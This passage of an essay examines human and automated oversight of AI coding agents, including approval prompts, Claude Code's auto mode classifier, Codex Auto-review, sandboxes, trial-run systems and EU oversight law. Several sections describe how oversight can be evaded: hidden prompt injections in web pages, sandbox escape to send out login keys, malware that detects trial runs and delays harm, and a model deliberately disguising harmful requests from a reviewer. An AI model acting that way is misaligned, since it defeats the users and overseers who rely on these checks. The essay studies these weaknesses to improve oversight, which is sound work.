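The prediction check has the better rationale, because it makes the reviewer form the kind of specific expectation that helped Petrov. It works only if she predicts the action before reading the agent's description; otherwise she can copy it. If the agent writes the questions, an attacker who controls it could make it ask about everything except the harmful part, a risk the pilot also examines.

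The wording of the questions will also matter. *VibeJam* (2026), which describes a platform for studying how people build websites with AI agents, gives an early indication. A language model wrote 27 questions about the finished sites. People correctly answered 87.5% of the questions about a site's features and 62.5% of those about which functions its code contained. Guessing would have produced 50%. If people either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about three quarters of the answers about features and one quarter of those about code. A question about what a command will do may therefore suit most reviewers better than one about how it works. But people answered these questions after the work was over, so the test shows gaps in their understanding, not whether a question during the work would have closed them.

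Doctors and pilots have long used related devices, such as checklists and a pause to consider another diagnosis. Researchers who study AI advice call them cognitive forcing functions, meant to interrupt a quick judgement and start a deliberate one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that such devices reduced overreliance on AI advice, compared with ordinary explanations. One device had people answer before they saw the AI's answer.

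The devices that worked best were also the ones people liked least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a dilemma for designers, who need to add enough friction to make people think but not so much that it overloads them, worsens their performance or reduces their trust. The dilemma is sharper for approval prompts because many users can switch them off. A check that raises the catch rate from 50% to 75% leaves people no safer if it leads a third of them to skip approval altogether.

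It is also unclear how well the results on AI advice apply to approval prompts. People who receive advice usually have a question they could answer themselves, so they can form an opinion first, whereas a reviewer often learns what the question is only when the agent makes its request. A design feature that makes people follow wrong advice less often may also make them reject good advice more often, so a test on approval prompts would have to count both the dangerous actions people approve and the harmless ones they reject.

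### A dozen prompts or several weeks

The best-supported change is to show the exact action together with the user's restriction and the steps that led to it. People who had this information missed far fewer dangers than people who saw a bare prompt, although they took more than twice as long. Some evidence also suggests that agreeing on a plan reduces the number of problematic actions. A plain statement of consequences, narrower rules and a prediction before approval are plausible changes, but nobody has yet shown that they help people catch more dangers. A set of broad rules that left most decisions to later prompts did worse than no rules.

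Even the better-supported results come from short sessions. Hossain's volunteers judged 12 requests in about 20 minutes, Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, and the people in Grunde-McLaughlin's controlled study judged eight answers. Habituation would barely show in such short sessions. At the rate of decline in the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, 12 unchanging warnings would reduce a catch rate of 87% to about 83%, a drop too small to detect in a group of 20 people. After 200 warnings, the rate would be about 3%.

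The warnings that changed their appearance are the only design discussed so far that has kept an advantage for as long as that experiment's three weeks. The dialogs that direct attention to one line also stayed effective under heavy repetition, but within a single session. A consequence screen might stay effective longer than either, because its text changes with every action. It might also lose its effect sooner, since a reviewer who has seen fifty harmless statements in the same place has good reason to stop reading them.

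A study that could settle this would be large but feasible. Suppose each participant answers 500 prompts over two weeks of ordinary work, and five of those prompts contain a planted danger. To distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 60% four times out of five, the researchers would need about 390 planted dangers per screen, which means 78 people per screen. They would need more people to allow for differences between participants, and still more to see whether the gap between the screens narrows from the first week to the second.

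## Dividing the decisions between people and software

Another way to relieve the reviewer is to hand most of her decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code, called auto mode, in March 2026. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Later versions of Claude Code start that way on every plan, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

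### What the software decides

Anthropic's documentation describes how auto mode handles an action:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require an approval prompt.
2. With a few exceptions, Claude Code runs read-only actions and edits files in the working directory without further review.
3. A classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
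4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside, changing a production system, or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It lets the agent install packages that the project already lists and push code to the project's own repository. A user can lift some blocks, but only with specific permission. "You can force-push" (overwrite the code's shared history) isn't enough unless she names the branch.

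Auto mode therefore passes few difficult cases to a person. Most blocked actions go back to the agent, and the user gets a notification instead of a question. If the user has told the agent to wait for her review, the classifier treats that as a reason to block. But the classifier rereads that instruction from the conversation each time, so the instruction stops working if context compaction removes it, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her e-mail. Compaction can't remove a "deny" rule in the settings.

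According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the automated reviewer in Codex handles only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with figures from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was asked three times instead of 720.

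The two reviewers also work from different information. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the results of its actions. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps out instructions an attacker has planted in a file. But the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and some results, and can look things up itself. It could find out who owns a job before the agent cancels it, but misleading text can also reach it. Anthropic found that adding the missing material made its classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions, though its set of real cases contained only 52 actions.

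Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, attacked both products with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with no reviewer. The GPT-5.6 Sol results are a better guide to what review can add, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded without Auto-review or a sandbox.

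### What the testers added to the classifier

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the classifier and the testers judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic gives enough figures to work out all four combinations:

| | Tester denied | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If either the classifier or the tester could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

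The gain was small mainly because the testers caught so few dangerous commands, but they also tended to miss the same ones as the classifier. They caught 15% of what the classifier caught and only 5% of what it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. They caught 6, and a shortfall that large is unlikely to be due to chance if the cases were independent of one another. Some commands were probably harder for both the testers and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

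This overlap would matter more with a better reviewer. Suppose she catches 60% of all dangerous commands. If her misses were independent of the classifier's, together they would catch 95.6%. In the study, the odds that a tester caught a command were about three times as high if the classifier had caught it too. With the same overlap, she would catch only about 35% of the commands the classifier missed, and together they would catch about 93%. An organisation that multiplies the two miss rates will therefore underestimate its risk.

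These results apply to people who were clicking through prompts to finish a task and saw only the text of the command. A person with other information, such as whose job the agent is about to cancel, could catch dangers that the classifier can't. That person would be more useful as a second check than someone who reads the same text as the classifier, only more slowly.

The study also leaves out the classifier's false alarm rate, which matters as much for software as for people. Anthropic reported that the version it released in March blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. That version missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, but the sample was so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the August version had a similar false alarm rate, it was far better than the testers at telling dangerous actions from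 harmless ones. But that rate may have changed when Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so sessions of that length would produce the same figure even if the classifier had never stopped anything dangerous.

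### What reaches the person

A system could instead send a person only the actions that its classifier flags. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the classifier flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then gets 287 prompts instead of 10,000, and 31% of them are dangerous instead of 1%. If she used to spend five seconds on each prompt, she could now spend nearly three minutes on each without working longer.

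The table compares this with two other arrangements. It assumes that a reviewer who answers every request catches 60% of the dangerous actions, and that all reviewers deny 5% of the harmless actions they are asked about.

| Arrangement | Prompts | Dangers stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person answers everything | 10,000 | 60 | 495 |
| The classifier blocks whatever it flags | 0 | 89 | 198 |
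| The classifier flags, and the person catches 80% of the dangers she sees | 287 | 71 | 10 |
| The classifier flags, and the person catches 15% of the dangers she sees | 287 | 13 | 10 |

A person who decides only flagged cases can't raise the catch rate above the classifier's 89%, and she lowers it whenever she approves a dangerous action. She helps by releasing harmless actions. The attentive reviewer in the third row releases 188 of them but also lets through 18 dangerous actions that the classifier would have blocked. If a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm, it would be better to let the classifier block everything it flags. The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers denied the commands that the classifier caught. A reviewer with that denial rate would approve most of the dangerous actions the classifier flagged.

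A real reviewer might do better than the testers, because seeing dangerous actions more often should make her less inclined to approve. But the harmless actions she sees would be the ones that look dangerous, so they would be harder to tell apart from the actions that are dangerous.

Filtering doesn't always make dangerous actions much more common among the prompts, either. Anthropic's March classifier had a quick first stage, which flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then cleared most of the flagged actions. A person could check these cleared actions, since the two stages disagreed about them. At the same rates, 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, would give the reviewer only about 812 prompts, but just ten of those would be dangerous. That is 1.3% of the prompts, compared with 1% of all the actions.

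The remaining 11 dangerous actions in the example are among the more than 9,700 that the classifier allowed, so the person never sees them, however carefully she reads. A random sample of 500 allowed actions would probably include none of the 11. Planting known dangerous actions would reveal more about what the classifier misses for the same effort.

A reviewer may also know less when a prompt arrives. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks in when he needs to. He uses some of the time he saves on prompts to run more agents, so he lacks the continuous view of events that air traffic controllers have.

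### Sandboxes

A sandbox removes permission prompts without the need to judge which commands are dangerous. Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts after adding one to Claude Code (InfoQ, 2026). The sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic explains that otherwise an agent taken over by an attacker could send out the user's login keys, or escape the sandbox through the file system and then reach the network.

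A sandbox's protection doesn't weaken with repetition, because the operating system blocks forbidden actions no matter how many it has already blocked. But Anthropic calls sandboxing high-maintenance, since the user has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs. A user who tires of this may make the sandbox too permissive. An agent can also do serious damage inside its working directory, where the unfinished work usually is.

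*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What this deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one project it removes only files that the build will recreate, while in another the same command removes the source code and the whole version history.

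### Undo and delayed execution

Being able to undo an action makes a miss less harmful, but someone still has to notice that it needs undoing. Wu and colleagues tested a system that lets the agent work on a temporary copy of the files and shows it what each command changed. They used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The agent reversed changes in 66. It never did in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Undoing also can't take back a password that the agent has already sent.

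A system called Caper postpones the decision on whether to allow a command until after a trial run. It runs the command in a container (an isolated copy of the working environment) with no network access, and records which files changed and what the command tried to connect to. An AI model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. If not, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

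Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that had the same request and the same command, to test whether the report improved the model's judgement or only made it stricter. The table shows how the same model did with different information.

| Information for the model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
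| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects recorded in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When given a prediction of an action's effects, the model stopped more harm but still blocked most of the harmless counterparts. It could tell dangerous actions from harmless ones when given the recorded effects. This is a gain in sensitivity, which has been hard to produce with the screens tested on people.

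The same experiment shows that automated review of command text often fails when the text doesn't make the danger clear. Auto mode let harm through in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the figure doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. It is still compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's study, where the commands were clearly dangerous from their text.

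Caper adds about half a second to each command it allows, not counting the time the model takes to decide. Its reports are short enough to show on a screen, typically under a kilobyte, but no one has tested whether they help people make better decisions. Caper's main weakness is that a malicious program could detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions until later. Caper also can't try out an action whose whole effect is outside the container, such as a payment.

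For those actions, software can wait before carrying out an approved request, for example by holding an e-mail for ten minutes. The reviewer can then cancel an approval she gave by accident, but a mistake she hasn't recognized will still go through unless another check catches it during the wait.

### Plans and irreversible actions

People seem to read plans more closely than commands, but an approved plan may be the last thing they check. In Claude Code, the first approval option on the usual menu also starts auto mode. Hurried users can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches between modes, approves the plan on this screen.

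A more selective approach is to prompt people only before actions that no one can reverse. Users interviewed by Vorwerck have adopted similar rules on their own. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action himself. At Nuro, engineers forbid the most dangerous deletions outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. A vendor chose these customers, so their practices show what some careful users do and may not be typical.

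With only a few such prompts a day, the reviewer can be strict and tolerate the extra false alarms. The hard part is deciding which actions should trigger a prompt. If the software goes by the wording of a command, it will prompt for the harmless deletion of a build folder but not for `make clean`, which can delete the same files. It is more reliable to put the control where the action takes effect. For example, a database can block the deletion of rows until a person confirms it, whatever command the agent used.

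### Objections to relying on a vendor's classifier

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests, using a tool that actually steals data. The agent would be following normal instructions, and he doesn't see how auto mode could stop it. Wu and colleagues' results on tasks with hidden harm suggest that his concern is justified. Willison would rather limit what agents can reach.

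Whether auto mode is the better choice depends on what a user would do without it. Its classifier is a clear improvement over skipping all checks, or over approving prompts as Anthropic's testers did. It may not be an improvement for someone who knows the system and reads every command, and Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

As a vendor, Anthropic benefits when agents can work longer without interruption. It also makes the agent and the classifier, sets the default and chose the tests. By default the classifier is a Claude model, like the agent in Claude Code, so the two may share blind spots. Users can print the classifier's rules and add their own, and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, but neither is enough for an outsider to measure the miss rate on the company's real traffic. Both companies know that attackers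 can get past their reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

It is also unclear who is to blame for a wrong approval. The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens". That makes sense for the production work he checks by hand, but it is harder to accept for an action that the software approved without showing it to anyone. The user chose to run the agent, but auto mode may have been on only because it was the default, and she had no chance to stop that action. If she carries all the blame, the company that sets the false alarm and miss rates has less reason to get them right.

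### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, or overreliance on a machine's advice. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

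High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Programming agents aren't a listed category, but an agent that an employer uses to rank job applicants would be high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

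Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so awareness of it is a modest goal. Article 14 requires more for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. With some exceptions, no one may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. If each of them catches 60% of the false matches, together they would catch 84%, but only if their errors are independent. The overlap between Anthropic's testers and its classifier is a reason to doubt that two people looking at the same picture would make independent errors.

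Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies then make faulty systems look acceptable. He proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. He also proposes that the public be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

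The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, raises similar concerns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns organisations against treating a human check as a safety net that justifies a defective system. It also warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, because the system may not recognise them as unusual. The 11 unflagged dangers in the example above are such cases.

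The European Data Protection Supervisor asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and to make sure they can overrule the system without fearing for their jobs. It describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. Staff were formally responsible for checking the demands. Many passed them on without a proper review because management's targets rewarded volume, and a clearer screen wouldn't have changed those targets.

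Neither critique opposes human review itself. Green's demand for evidence is the stricter of the two, and an organisation could meet part of it with a count like the one in Anthropic's study that also included harmless cases. The organisation would then know how many dangerous actions its reviewers catch that the software misses, and how much harmless work they stop.
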